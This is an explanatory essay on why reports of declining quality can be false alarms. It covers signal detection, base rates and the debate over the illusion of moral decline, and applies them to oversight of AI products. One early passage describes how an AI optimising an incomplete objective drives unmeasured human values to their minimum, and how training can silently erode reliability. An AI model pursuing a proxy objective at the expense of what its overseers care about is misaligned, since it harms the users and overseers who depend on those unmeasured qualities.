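# Illusions of decline and false alarms about deteriorating quality

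## What a report of decline claims, and how it can be wrong

A report of decline is a claim by a user, worker or observer that something is worse than it was before. Patients make such claims about reformulated medicines, and regulars make them about restaurants under new management. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the AI company Anthropic traced complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code, to three real changes. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, however, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that people judged unchanged AI models more harshly over time.

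A report of decline may reflect degradation, a real fall in the quality of the thing itself, or it may be a false alarm, when the thing has not declined at all. The two feel much the same to the person making the report. The overseer, the person or body responsible for the system's quality, has to tell them apart and decide what to do about the report.

### Why overseers depend on such reports

An overseer with good measurements still has reason to consider people's impressions, because measurements cover only part of what people care about, and people tend to put more effort into what is measured. For example, a hospital trying to shorten its patients' stays can do so by sending some of them home too early, which improves the length-of-stay figure but makes the care worse.

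This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. His original claim, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

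In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a machine whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In the model, resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. They proved that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to increase an included attribute and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

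Their example is a system that picks content for a social feed. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four scores. Resources are limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. If no score can fall below zero, overall value is highest, at 20, when each attribute scores 5. Fully optimising the two measured attributes raises each to about 7.1 and leaves the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Overall value therefore falls by 29%, even though the measured part rises by 41%, from 10 to 14.1.

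The theorem applies to optimisation that runs to its end, but real systems usually stop earlier. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, the total rose for a while before it fell. They also show that a person who can revise the objective at intervals can end up better off, but that person needs some way of learning what the objective leaves out. Adding the missing attributes may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same model, gives conditions under which an objective can lead to catastrophe even though it includes every attribute that people care about.

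An unmeasured quality is a property that people care about but that no metric or training objective tracks. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) deliberately produced a loss of this kind in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. After they trained five language models to give warmer answers, error rates on safety-critical tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, while scores on standard benchmarks held steady. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute the cause in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. In their experiments, even training that left the tone neutral made models less reliable, and they blame the mismatch between the training material and the test tasks. Both teams still found a loss of reliability, and a developer who checked only the standard benchmarks in the first experiment would have missed it.

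People sometimes notice failures that automatic monitors miss. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and monitors caught the rest. Invalid output in particular was often spotted by users. The figures for people include reports from Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. The share may have fallen since then, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of the monitors had been adapted from other kinds of software.

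Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, reports a higher figure from a much smaller sample. Of 36 public AI incidents, 19 set off no alert and were found only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. This is one independent researcher's count, drawn largely from court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems, which probably over-represent failures that lasted long enough to do harm. Bajaj also cites a case from another researcher, Pandey, in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. Someone who read that output every day might well have felt that something was wrong, and when nobody measures a quality, that feeling may be the only sign of its decline.

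### Five things that can change

Someone who says that a service is worse than last year has only a present impression and has to compare it with a memory or an expectation, whereas an engineer who says that a room is colder than yesterday can compare two readings from the same thermometer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu say that when people complain, they are comparing what they receive with what they expected.

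*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that people report a fall in morality when they compare the past with the present, but surveys that asked only about the present, and repeated the question over decades, recorded no fall. People can also err in the other direction. According to the research reviewed in *The Improvement Default*, they tend to presume decline in society at large but improvement in themselves and those close to them. A craftsman may therefore fail to notice that his own work is getting worse.

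Suppose a regular customer says the food at a neighbourhood restaurant is worse than it used to be. At least five things could have changed, and each needs a separate check.

- The thing itself. The kitchen has switched to a cheaper stock. The check is a comparison with a frozen reference, meaning a preserved earlier version, sample or test that cannot have changed. Here the old recipe can serve: the cook makes the soup both ways, and the customer tastes the two without knowing which is which.
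- The cases one sees. The customer has joined a local forum where people post about bad meals and nobody posts about ordinary ones. This is biased exposure: seeing a larger share of the bad cases than actually occurs. The check is a count that includes the good cases, such as plates sent back out of all plates served, this year and last, or a random sample of meals.
- The memory. The customer has forgotten the dull dinners of five years ago, or remembers them without the irritation. This is biased memory, in which past bad cases, or the feelings attached to them, fade faster than good ones. The check is something that somebody wrote down at the time.
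- The acceptance standard, which is the level of quality a judge requires before calling something good enough. The customer has since eaten in better restaurants. The check is to serve a dish that has certainly not changed and see whether the customer's verdict on it has.
- The use made of the thing. The customer used to come on quiet Tuesdays for the stew and now comes on Saturdays and orders fish. The check is to repeat the old use: stew, on a Tuesday.

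More than one of these can be at work at once. A real decline in the soup will fill the forum with complaints, which will then make the decline look larger than it is. So an overseer who finds that customers have grown stricter may have explained part of the complaint, but still doesn't know whether the soup has gotten worse.

The overseer can use the same preserved dish for two tests, but must keep them separate. If the customer tastes old and new together and prefers the old, the soup has declined. If the customer now gives the old soup a lower mark than he gave it five years ago, his standard has changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu point out that a judge whose standard has changed may demand more, or may look harder and notice flaws that were always there. Either change makes the judge harder to please, and they could not separate the two in their data.

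Only a change in the thing itself is degradation. A report that arises only from the other four causes counts here as a false alarm, though the person making it may have a fair grievance. If someone's work has become harder, for example, a tool that hasn't changed serves them less well. For this reason, Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that platforms publish two figures, one measuring quality against a fixed standard and one measuring current satisfaction.

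### Hits, misses and the readiness to report

Whatever produces a report, there are four ways for the report and the facts to line up.

| | Someone reports a decline | Nobody reports a decline |
|---|---|---|
| The thing has declined | Hit | Miss |
| The thing has not declined | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A hit becomes a miss if an overseer dismisses a user's correct report of decline. The outcome for the system is the same as if the user had said nothing, so "miss" covers both cases.

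Scoring observers by how many real declines they catch mixes sensitivity with the reporting criterion. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell a decline from no decline, and the reporting criterion is how bad things have to seem before the observer reports a decline.

An observer forms a new impression of a service every week. Impressions vary by chance, so a bad week can feel fine and a normal week can feel bad. The impressions from many weeks without a decline form a bell curve, and those from many weeks with one form a second curve of the same width, shifted towards "worse". Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion is how bad an impression must be for the observer to complain.

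Suppose this observer reports 80% of real declines and complains in 20% of the weeks when nothing has changed. Then the overseer puts a complaint button on every page, and the observer starts to report milder suspicions. Hits rise to 92.5% and false alarms to 40.5%. The line has moved but the curves haven't, so the observer is no better at telling the two kinds of week apart.

The standard measure of sensitivity, d-prime, confirms this. It is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The formula is d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into its position on a standard bell curve. D-prime was 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 before the button appeared and 1.44 − (−0.24) = 1.68 afterwards.

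An overseer needs both rows of the table to see that the observer became neither sharper nor less reliable. Looking only at the real declines would suggest the first, and looking only at the quiet weeks would suggest the second. Similarly, false complaints can double just because people report more readily, with no change in the service or in anyone's ability to observe it.

Automatic monitors involve the same trade-off, but with a criterion that an engineer has written down. One Microsoft alarm that Chen, Yan and colleagues reproduce goes off when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. Lowering the threshold to 2% would catch more real faults but also cause more false alarms. False alarms made up 11.0% of incidents in the generative-AI services, against 3.8% elsewhere, so automation does not eliminate the problem.

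### Why the base rate matters

The likelihood that a report of decline is right depends on both the observer's record of hits and false alarms and the base rate, which is how often real declines occur. Suppose the same customer eats at two restaurants. One has had the same cook, suppliers and menu for ten years, while the owner of the other changes something every week, often to save money. There are hardly any declines to notice at the first restaurant, so nearly every complaint the customer makes there will be a false alarm, however good the customer's palate is. The same complaint deserves much more credit at the second restaurant.

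Overseers seldom know the base rate exactly, but they can start to estimate it from a log of recent changes and the number of earlier changes that did harm. But logs are incomplete. Bajaj lists silent updates by an outside supplier as a distinct type of failure in AI systems, and a team that relies on such a supplier can have a product that changed without any entry in its log. The record of past declines has a worse flaw, because it depends on how the overseer treated past reports. An overseer who has dismissed every complaint will have few confirmed declines on file, which will then look like a good reason to dismiss the next complaint.

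An overseer who dismisses every report of decline will miss every real decline that the instruments cannot detect, and those are the ones the overseer needs people's impressions to catch. Dismissal is still tempting where declines are rare, because it is right most of the time.

Believing every report avoids that problem but creates others. An overseer who acts on every report lets whoever complains most readily set the criterion for the whole system. The overseer will also spend time looking for faults that do not exist, and will reverse changes that were harmless or helpful. If the complaints come from a rising standard, repairs will not stop them. A customer who has been eating in better restaurants will still send the soup back after the cook returns to the old stock.

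## Weighing a shared belief in decline: the evidence on morality and crime

The more often people agree on declines that never happened, the less an overseer can conclude from thousands of people reporting one. Morality and crime are useful cases because pollsters have asked about morality for seventy years, and people's answers about crime can be compared with records.

### Seventy years of the same answer

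Mastroianni and Gilbert searched the archives of major polling organisations for questions about how other people's morality had changed. Their first study covers 177 questions that pollsters put to representative samples of Americans between 1949 and 2019, with 220,772 respondents. A typical question asked whether society had become more or less honest and ethical over the last few decades. On 84% of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. The share of respondents who said so showed no significant trend over the seventy years.

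People outside the United States share the belief. On 58 polling items used in 59 other countries between 1996 and 2007, a majority reported moral decline 86% of the time. The answers also reflected more than general gloom. Americans reported more decline over longer periods than over shorter ones, as they should if they think the decline is continuous, and they saw improvement in some areas. For example, 59% said that the treatment of African Americans had improved.

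Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that old poll questions have faults. Some did not specify which values or which part of the past they meant, and the questions measured whether people saw a decline but not how large it was. So in studies 2a to 2c the researchers asked Americans in 2020 to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in various years, on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Participants | Average rating of people in 2020 | Average ratings of people in earlier years |
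|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 698 | 4.39 | 4.76 for 2010; 4.91 for 2000 |
| 2b | 148 | 4.28 | 4.49 for 2016; 4.66 for 2010 |
| 2c | 347 | 4.28 | 4.89 for the year they turned 20; 5.20 for their birth year |

Participants saw a decline even between 2016 and 2020, but that result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes the people excluded for failing attention or consistency checks. Conservatives perceived more decline than liberals in studies 2a and 2c, but liberals perceived it too. Older people in study 2c reported a larger total decline than younger people only because they were looking back over more years. Both groups reported the same decline per year.

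Study 3 asked 319 people what caused the moral decline they saw between 2005 and 2020. Participants believed both that individuals had become less moral and that less moral people had replaced more moral ones as generations changed, so they were not only blaming the young. Their views on how individuals had changed were a better predictor of their overall judgment than their views on generational replacement.

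The evidence that this belief is common is stronger than the evidence that it has held steady. *Bad to worse?* (2026), a post on the public opinion blog Just the Social Facts, points out that the 177 items include more than 70 different questions, and that the analysis did not adjust for which question pollsters asked in which year. If the early questions drew gloomier answers, they could hide a real rise in pessimism. The post tracks two questions that pollsters repeated often. Satisfaction with the country's direction on morals and ethics fell clearly, while answers on whether moral values were getting better or worse showed no clear trend.

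Mastroianni and Gilbert's margin of error also does not rule out change. If their estimate is in percentage points per year, it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 17 over the seventy years.

### From a constant belief to an illusion

A constant belief in moral decline could still be true, just as people living on an eroding cliff would be right to say every year that it had shrunk. To show that the belief is mistaken, Mastroianni and Gilbert needed evidence about morality itself, or the nearest thing to it.

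Study 4 used 107 survey items that asked Americans about the present. Some asked for a general view, such as whether people mostly try to be helpful or mostly look out for themselves. Others asked about events, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. Pollsters had used each item at least twice, ten or more years apart, between 1965 and 2020, and about 4.5 million people had answered. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance in the answers. Data from 7.4 million respondents in other countries gave a similar result.

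If people really had become less kind and honest between 2000 and 2020, by as much as the participants in study 2a thought, then people describing their own time in 2000 should have given higher ratings than people describing theirs in 2020. If such ratings stay flat for decades while majorities keep reporting a decline, either the decline did not happen or people have come to give the same rating to worse behaviour. Mastroianni and Gilbert argue against the second explanation and conclude that the decline is an illusion, which they think biased exposure and biased memory could produce together.

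Every May since 2002, Gallup has asked Americans in the same survey to rate the country's moral values and to say whether they are getting better or worse. According to Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), 40% rated moral values as "poor" in 2002, and 40% did so in 2020. In every survey from 2002 to 2020, between 64% and 82% said that moral values were getting worse. If they had worsened in each of those years, ratings should have been lower in 2020 than in 2002.

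The share answering "poor" then rose to 54% in 2023, fell to 44% in 2025 and reached a record 56% in May 2026. The latest poll surveyed about 1,000 people and had a margin of error of 4 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a 12-point rise in a year. On this question, at least, Americans now describe the present differently than they did in 2002.

Poll answers about moral values are weak evidence of a real fall in morality, because they depend so much on politics. Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Moral Values Hits New Low* breaks them down by party. In 2024, 73% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats rated moral values as poor. In 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office, the figures were 37% and 48%. The share of Republicans who said that values were getting worse fell from 97% in 2023 to 39% in 2025, then rose to 67% in 2026.

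The honesty of ordinary Americans can hardly have changed that much in two years, let alone in opposite directions for the two parties. A question about "moral values in this country" seems to measure, among other things, how people feel about the country's leadership. If a change of president can move the rating this far, the flat ratings from 2002 to 2020 are also weaker evidence than they look.

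*The Illusion of the Illusion of Moral Decline*, an essay from Against Professional Philosophy, argues that both sets of answers could be true. People in a quiet city might see no change in those around them and still be right that the wider society was getting worse. That may apply to questions about how others treated the respondent yesterday, but not to Gallup's pair, since both ask about the whole country. The essay's stronger point is that a conflict between two sets of answers does not show which set is wrong. The reason for trusting the ratings of the present more is that they don't depend on memory.

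### Short periods and indirect measures

In *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubts that the ratings of the present show the decline to be an illusion. His first objection is that they cover too short a period. The belief in decline goes back to 1949, but among the more objective questions in study 4, he found only one that went back to the 1960s and three from the 1970s. Most covered roughly 2000 to 2015. He argues that people who talk about the good old days rarely mean the year 2000, and that even a steady decline might be too small to notice over fifteen years.

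Only one of the questions dates from the 1960s. It asked respondents whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. About 34% said yes then and about 37% in recent surveys, although by Alexander's figures violent crime was about 2.5 times as common as in the 1960s. He suggests that many people moved to the suburbs as crime rose, so they felt as safe in their new neighbourhood as they once had in the old one.

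Crime rates are an imperfect measure of morality too. The United States now imprisons three to four times as large a share of its people as it did in the 1960s, and some of those prisoners would otherwise be committing crimes. Prisons might therefore keep the crime rate down while behaviour gets worse. Alexander does not claim that this has happened. He notes that violent crime is lower than it was in 1990, and he uses the comparison with the 1960s to show that poll answers can stay flat while what they are meant to measure changes greatly.

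He also doubts that the polls could detect even a large change. In surveys from 2002 and 2013, only about half of respondents said that the treatment of gay people had improved, though he thinks it was improving very quickly at the time. If people miss a change of that size, their failure to report a smaller one is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

Mastroianni and Gilbert anticipated part of this criticism. They imagine residents of Los Angeles calling the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, though by 2022 they had got used to far more cars. The meaning of "moral" could have shifted in the same way. They answer that most items in study 4 ask about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in line. It is hard to see how "stranger" or "line" could have changed meaning enough to hide a fall in the number of people who do this. Replying to readers of his newsletter, Experimental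 History, Mastroianni lists other acts that showed no change, including giving blood, offering someone a seat and carrying a stranger's bags.

This is a good reply to the worry about words, but not to the worry about time. The queue example compares 2010 with 2020, which leaves out most of the period over which people believe morality has declined. Many of the questions also ask people to report their own good deeds, and people may exaggerate them to the same degree in every decade.

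### What a tiny R-squared can hide

Study 4 includes an older survey question about whether most people can be trusted. According to Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, the share of Americans who say yes fell from about 45% to about 30% over roughly fifty years. Mastroianni and Gilbert classed this change as negligible because the survey year explained only about 0.8% of the variance in the answers. Alexander correctly suspected that this statistic made a large fall look small, though he said he was unsure of the mathematics.

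The statistic is R-squared, the share of the variation in the answers that the year alone predicts. Suppose each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the share of yeses falls evenly from 45% to 30%, and the same number of people answer each year. The calculation then has three steps.

- The average share over the whole period is 37.5%. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share of yeses times the share of noes, so the total variance is 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234.
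- The part due to the year is the variance of the yearly shares. For values spread evenly over a range, the variance is the square of the range divided by 12, which gives 0.15² ÷ 12 = 0.0019.
- R-squared is the second figure divided by the first: 0.0019 ÷ 0.234 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The result is small because people in any one year disagree with each other far more than one year's average differs from another's. Even if trust fell evenly from 100% to zero, the year would explain only a third of the variance in individual answers. If one used yearly averages instead, the year would explain nearly all the variance in the steady fall from 45% to 30%, even though that fall is the same size either way.

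The published R-squared figures could hide changes that few people would call negligible. On a yes-or-no question where opinion is about evenly split, an R-squared of 0.3% fits a steady change of 9 or 10 percentage points, and one of 1% fits a change of 17 points.

Mastroianni and Gilbert ran a second check, but it does not solve the problem. They tested whether all the plausible values for the slope lay within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, a range they treated as equivalent to zero. For a yes-or-no answer, a tenth of a standard deviation is at most 5 percentage points. If the slope is the change per year, as their description of the method suggests, a fall from 100% to zero over fifty years would count as no change, because it is only 2 points a year. If they first rescaled time so that one unit was a standard deviation of the survey years, the range would correspond to an R-squared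 of 1%, and the fall in trust would still fit within it.

Their better argument does not need R-squared. In his newsletter, Experimental History, Mastroianni says that some of the indicators rose a little, others fell a little, and on average they did not change. R-squared cannot support that statement because it is the same for a rise as for a fall, but a list of the changes in percentage points, with plus and minus signs, could support it.

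Mastroianni told a reader of Experimental History that the earliest surveys were very noisy, and that any real fall in trust was "maybe a few percentage points at most". That is hard to reconcile with the R-squared of 0.8% in his own paper, because a steady fall of 3 points would give about 0.03%. If Alexander read the paper's supplement correctly, the trend line fell by about 15 points.

A fall in trust does not necessarily mean a fall in morality, though. Someone who reads more about fraud may trust strangers less even if strangers are as honest as ever. Countries with high ratings of morality do not always have high trust, either. In Indonesia, according to the online magazine The Argument, 92% of people say their fellow citizens have good morals, but far fewer say that most people can be trusted. The trust series therefore refutes the claim that all the ratings of the present stayed flat,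 but it does not prove moral decline.

### Whose morality?

Alexander's other main objection is that Mastroianni and Gilbert left out parts of morality. He looked through about a hundred of their measures of current morality for Astral Codex Ten and found none that dealt with sex, marriage, drugs, religion, patriotism or hard work. An American born in 1940 might have learned that morality meant going to church and staying away from marijuana. By those standards morality has declined, since by Alexander's figures church membership fell from 75% to 50% between 1940 and 2020 and marijuana use rose from 4% to 49%.

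Alexander proposes that every generation judges the present by the standards it grew up with. Later generations are not trying to meet those standards, so they will usually fall short. This would explain why people tend to date the start of the decline to around their own birth. Mastroianni and Gilbert found this pattern in a later study, and Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* (2024) reproduced the result with 533 participants.

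Mastroianni answers in Experimental History that he and Gilbert left out contested topics on purpose because they wanted to study the parts of morality on which nearly everyone agrees. They got the same results when they asked about kindness or honesty instead. He adds that these agreed parts are also what most people mean by moral decline, and polls offer some support for that. When Gallup asked Americans in 2012 and 2022 to name the most important problem with the country's moral values, the most common answer was the way people treat each other. But in 2022 Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to give that answer, so many people who report moral decline may well have something else in mind.

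In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*, Alexander admitted he was somewhat embarrassed to have missed this answer. He still thought that the paper's title and its opening quotation from the Roman historian Livy suggested a broader result than the data supported. He also still objected that even the meaning of "kind" can change. The biblical Abraham fed any traveller who came to his door, but he kept slaves and sent one of them into the desert with her child. His contemporaries would probably have called him kinder than people today, but most people today would disagree.

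Research on changing norms partly supports both sides. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, used surveys from 94 societies to estimate how opinion had moved on 33 moral issues. The odds that a person considered homosexuality justifiable rose by a factor of about 1.9 per decade, enough to take acceptance from 30% to 45%. Acceptance of divorce and soft drugs also rose quickly. Mastroianni and Gilbert left out topics like these, and someone who holds to the old norms has good reason to say that society has moved away from them. Acceptance of lying hardly changed, which fits the view that standards of honesty are more stable. However, in the 16 societies with data, people became more willing to justify keeping money they had found.

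Norms have not all become more permissive either. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues compared ratings of ordinary behaviour with ratings from twenty years earlier in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). People had become more tolerant of crying or wearing headphones in public, but less tolerant of flirting and arguing. In the United States, some views on sex and family have recently become stricter. According to Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* (2026), the share of Americans who consider having a baby outside marriage morally acceptable fell from 70% in 2022 to 58% in 2026.

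If people now object more to inconsiderate behaviour, ratings of how considerate others are could stay flat while behaviour improves. A shifting standard can therefore bias study 4 in either direction, and the data on norms do not show the direction of the overall bias.

Alexander's hypothesis describes reports of decline that are true by the reporter's own standard, and so are neither memory errors nor false alarms in the usual sense. If a restaurant's new chef replaces its rich sauces with lighter food, a regular who loved the sauces is right, by his standard, to say that the cooking has got worse. Better evidence about the past would not change his mind, because he and the chef disagree about what good cooking is. An overseer who receives such a report has to find out what the person means by "worse" before testing the claim.

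### Two cases with better records

Laboratory games allow a more direct comparison between belief and fact. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they cooperate than if they both refuse. Researchers have recorded how often people cooperate in such games since the 1950s. As Mastroianni reports in Experimental History, a team led by Mingliang Yuan gathered these studies and found that cooperation had risen by about 10 percentage points between 1956 and 2017, although the team had expected to find that people had become more selfish.

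Mastroianni and Gilbert then explained the game to a new group of people and offered them a bonus for correctly estimating how cooperation had changed. On average, the participants estimated that it had fallen by 10 points, when it had actually risen by 10.

One reader of Experimental History suggested another explanation for the poll results, that people who say morality is getting worse may just mean that it is bad. Mastroianni agreed that people do not separate the two very well. But the participants in his experiment slightly overestimated how often people cooperate and still believed that cooperation had fallen, so a low opinion of human nature cannot have been the whole reason.

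Choices in a laboratory game are a narrow sample of human behaviour, as Mastroianni concedes. But the guess and the record concern the same quantity, which is not true of most of the surveys. The comparison is the strongest single piece of evidence that people perceive declines in decency that have not occurred.

Crime offers a similar comparison outside the laboratory. The Pew Research Center's *What the data says about crime in the U.S.* (2024) reports that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, at least 60% of Americans said there was more crime in the country than a year earlier. Between 1993 and 2022, the violent crime rate fell by 49% according to police figures collected by the FBI, and by 71% according to a large government survey that asks people whether they have been victims, including of crimes nobody reported to the police. The two sources have different weaknesses, so their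 agreement on the direction makes a long-term rise very unlikely.

People were sometimes right that crime was rising. In 2020, for example, the number of murders rose by nearly 30%, and a large majority said that crime was rising. But large majorities had also said so in many years when it was falling. Violent crime also rose steeply between the 1960s and the early 1990s, so someone who decided in 1990 that crime was rising and never revised that opinion would have been right at first.

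### What a popular belief in decline is worth

A public that reports a decline almost every year has a high hit rate and a high false-alarm rate. Suppose that a majority reports a decline in 90% of the periods when there is one and in 80% of the periods when there is not, and that real declines occur in 20% of periods. Out of 100 periods, the majority will report 18 real declines and 64 false ones, so its reports are right 18 times out of 82, or 22% of the time. Hearing the majority report a decline therefore raises the overseer's estimate of the chance of one from 20% to 22%.

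Polling more people would measure the belief more precisely without making it much more likely to be true. A thousand witnesses are far more convincing than one if each observed the matter independently, but people who follow the same news and share the same habits of memory tend to make the same mistake.

By the same arithmetic, if people believe in a decline whether or not it is happening, their belief is not evidence that things are fine either. Evidence that a public is prone to imagine declines does not establish that it is imagining this one. The overseer is left with roughly the base rate and needs other information to do better.

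The overseer may find some of that information in the survey itself by looking for unusual results. The overseer learns little from a figure that stays near 70% every year, but a sudden rise to 90% needs an explanation. The cause may be something other than real decline, as the swings among Republican voters suggest, so it helps to check whether the rise appears in groups that have little else in common. In 2026, for instance, Republicans, Democrats and independents all became more likely to rate the country's moral values as poor. A rise in all three groups is less likely to be a simple reaction to one's own party losing power, though it does not show that anyone's behaviour got worse.

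Specific answers are also more informative than general ones. The Americans who reported moral decline also said that the treatment of some minorities had improved, so people can distinguish between trends when asked to. If most of a restaurant's regulars say every year that the food is getting worse, the owner learns very little from hearing it again, but a complaint that the soup has become watery while the bread is as good as ever gives the owner a reason to check the soup.

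## Checking the remembered past

A restaurant regular who says the soup has become watery is comparing tonight's bowl with his memory of earlier ones. If people remember good and bad meals differently, a kitchen that has never changed can seem to be getting worse.

Mastroianni and Gilbert think people believe in moral decline because biased exposure makes the present look worse than it is, and biased memory later makes the same period look better than it did at the time. They call this account BEAM, for "biased exposure and memory".

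### How a steady world can seem to get worse

Suppose the people of a town perform 80 good acts and 20 bad ones every year. One resident notices all the bad acts but only half of the good ones. Of the 60 acts she notices, 40 are good, so the present looks 67% good to her.

Some years later she has forgotten half of the bad acts and a fifth of the good ones. She now remembers 32 good acts and 10 bad, so the old year looks 76% good. The new year also has 80 good acts and 20 bad ones, but it looks 67% good, as the old year did at the time. She concludes that the town has got worse by 9 percentage points.

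The true figure was 80% all along. She underrates both years, the present more than the past, so she has not idealised the past. But if she forgets at the same rates for another period of the same length, she will remember about 26 good acts and 5 bad ones from the old year. That year will then look 84% good, which is better than it was.

In this example, forgetting creates the apparent decline. If she noticed bad acts twice as readily but forgot nothing, she would rate both years 67% good, which is too low but shows no decline. If she noticed everything and forgot as before, the present would look 80% good and the past 86%, so she would still see a decline.

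Biased exposure can create an apparent trend by itself only if the bias grows. If the resident joins a local crime forum and starts to notice bad acts three times as readily as good ones, the share of good acts among those they notice now drops to 57%, even if they forget nothing. *How should we approach negative news in the media?* reports that negative sentiment in news and headlines appears to have risen over time, so something similar may be happening to news audiences in general.

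The forgetting never stops, so the illusion can continue indefinitely. In Nautilus' *Is Morality in Decline?*, Mastroianni describes how people can look bad every day but always seem to have been better the day before. That would help explain why young people also report moral decline, and at the same yearly rate as older people.

### Friends, and the years before birth

Mastroianni and Gilbert tested two predictions of their account. People should see less decline, or none, among those they know personally, because their information about these people is mostly positive. They should also see less decline in periods before they were born, because they have no memories of those years that could fade.

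In study 5a, 283 Americans used the scale from the earlier studies to rate people as they were in 2005 and in 2020. They rated people in general 0.36 points lower for 2020. They thought individuals had become worse by 0.15 points over those years, but that individuals they knew personally had improved by 0.23 points. They saw a decline from the older people who had left their lives to the younger people who had entered them, though it was smaller than the decline they saw between generations at large.

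The smaller decline fits the arithmetic above better than the improvement does. If the resident notices her friends' good acts twice as readily as their bad ones, her friends look 89% good now and 93% good in memory, which is a smaller decline but not an improvement. Mastroianni and Gilbert have a fuller mathematical model in which the trend can reverse, but the improvement also has simpler explanations. For instance, people choose their company, so someone who became unpleasant after 2005 may have dropped out of the participant's life by 2020, leaving mostly the friends who had stayed the same or improved. Mastroianni and Gilbert say there are surely many reasons why people think differently about those they know.

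In Study 5b, 387 people rated five points in time, from 40 years before their birth to 2021. When Clearer Thinking replicated the study, it registered the analysis in advance, which Mastroianni and Gilbert had not done. The table shows how the average rating changed from each point to the next.

| Period | Mastroianni and Gilbert | Clearer Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 20 years before birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |
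| 20 years before birth to birth | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Birth to age 20 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Age 20 to the present | −0.68 | −0.73 |

Neither study found a significant change before birth, and both found a significant fall after it. Before Clearer Thinking collected its data, Mastroianni had written that he would be surprised to see more decline before birth than after it. He was less sure about the small fall between birth and age 20, and that caution was reasonable. Anderson (2025), *Replication of "The Illusion of Moral Decline" by Mastroianni & Gilbert*, a student project, repeated study 2c with 86 usable participants and found a fall of 0.28 points over those years, too little to rule out chance.

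The pattern is therefore well supported, but it is also predicted by Scott Alexander's account, in which each generation judges by its own early standards. He argues at Astral Codex Ten that his account fits the data even better, because people rated the period 40 years before their birth slightly lower than the period 20 years before it. Faded memories cannot explain a difference between two periods that no participant remembers.

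That difference was not significant in either study, but the two estimates are almost identical. Pooling them gives a rise of 0.09 points with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the rise may well be real, though it is only about a tenth of the fall that people saw after their birth. Alexander's account is harder to reconcile with the Prisoner's Dilemma results, because a change in moral standards does not change how often players cooperate. People guessed that cooperation had fallen although it had risen.

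Mastroianni and Gilbert write that studies 5a and 5b make their mechanism a viable candidate but do not show that it caused the illusion. The case for it depends partly on whether people notice and remember in the way it requires.

### Do people attend more to bad news?

The resident's tendency to notice bad acts twice as readily as good ones was made up for the calculation. Researchers have measured a much weaker preference for bad news.

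Some of the best evidence comes from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same story by showing them to visitors at random. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, having committed to their hypotheses before receiving the data. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Visitors clicked on about 1.4% of the headlines they saw, so one more negative word brought roughly three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared.

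The effect is reliable but tiny, and it concerns how a story is worded, not which events are reported. Editors may amplify it if they always keep the winning headline, because that turns a slight preference among readers into a consistent policy. Even so, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines.

The physiological evidence is less consistent. Soroka, Fournier and Nir showed news videos to 1,156 people in 17 countries and measured their heart rates and skin conductance, which rises with arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories. But the effect was not statistically significant in every country, and individuals differed greatly, as the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* points out.

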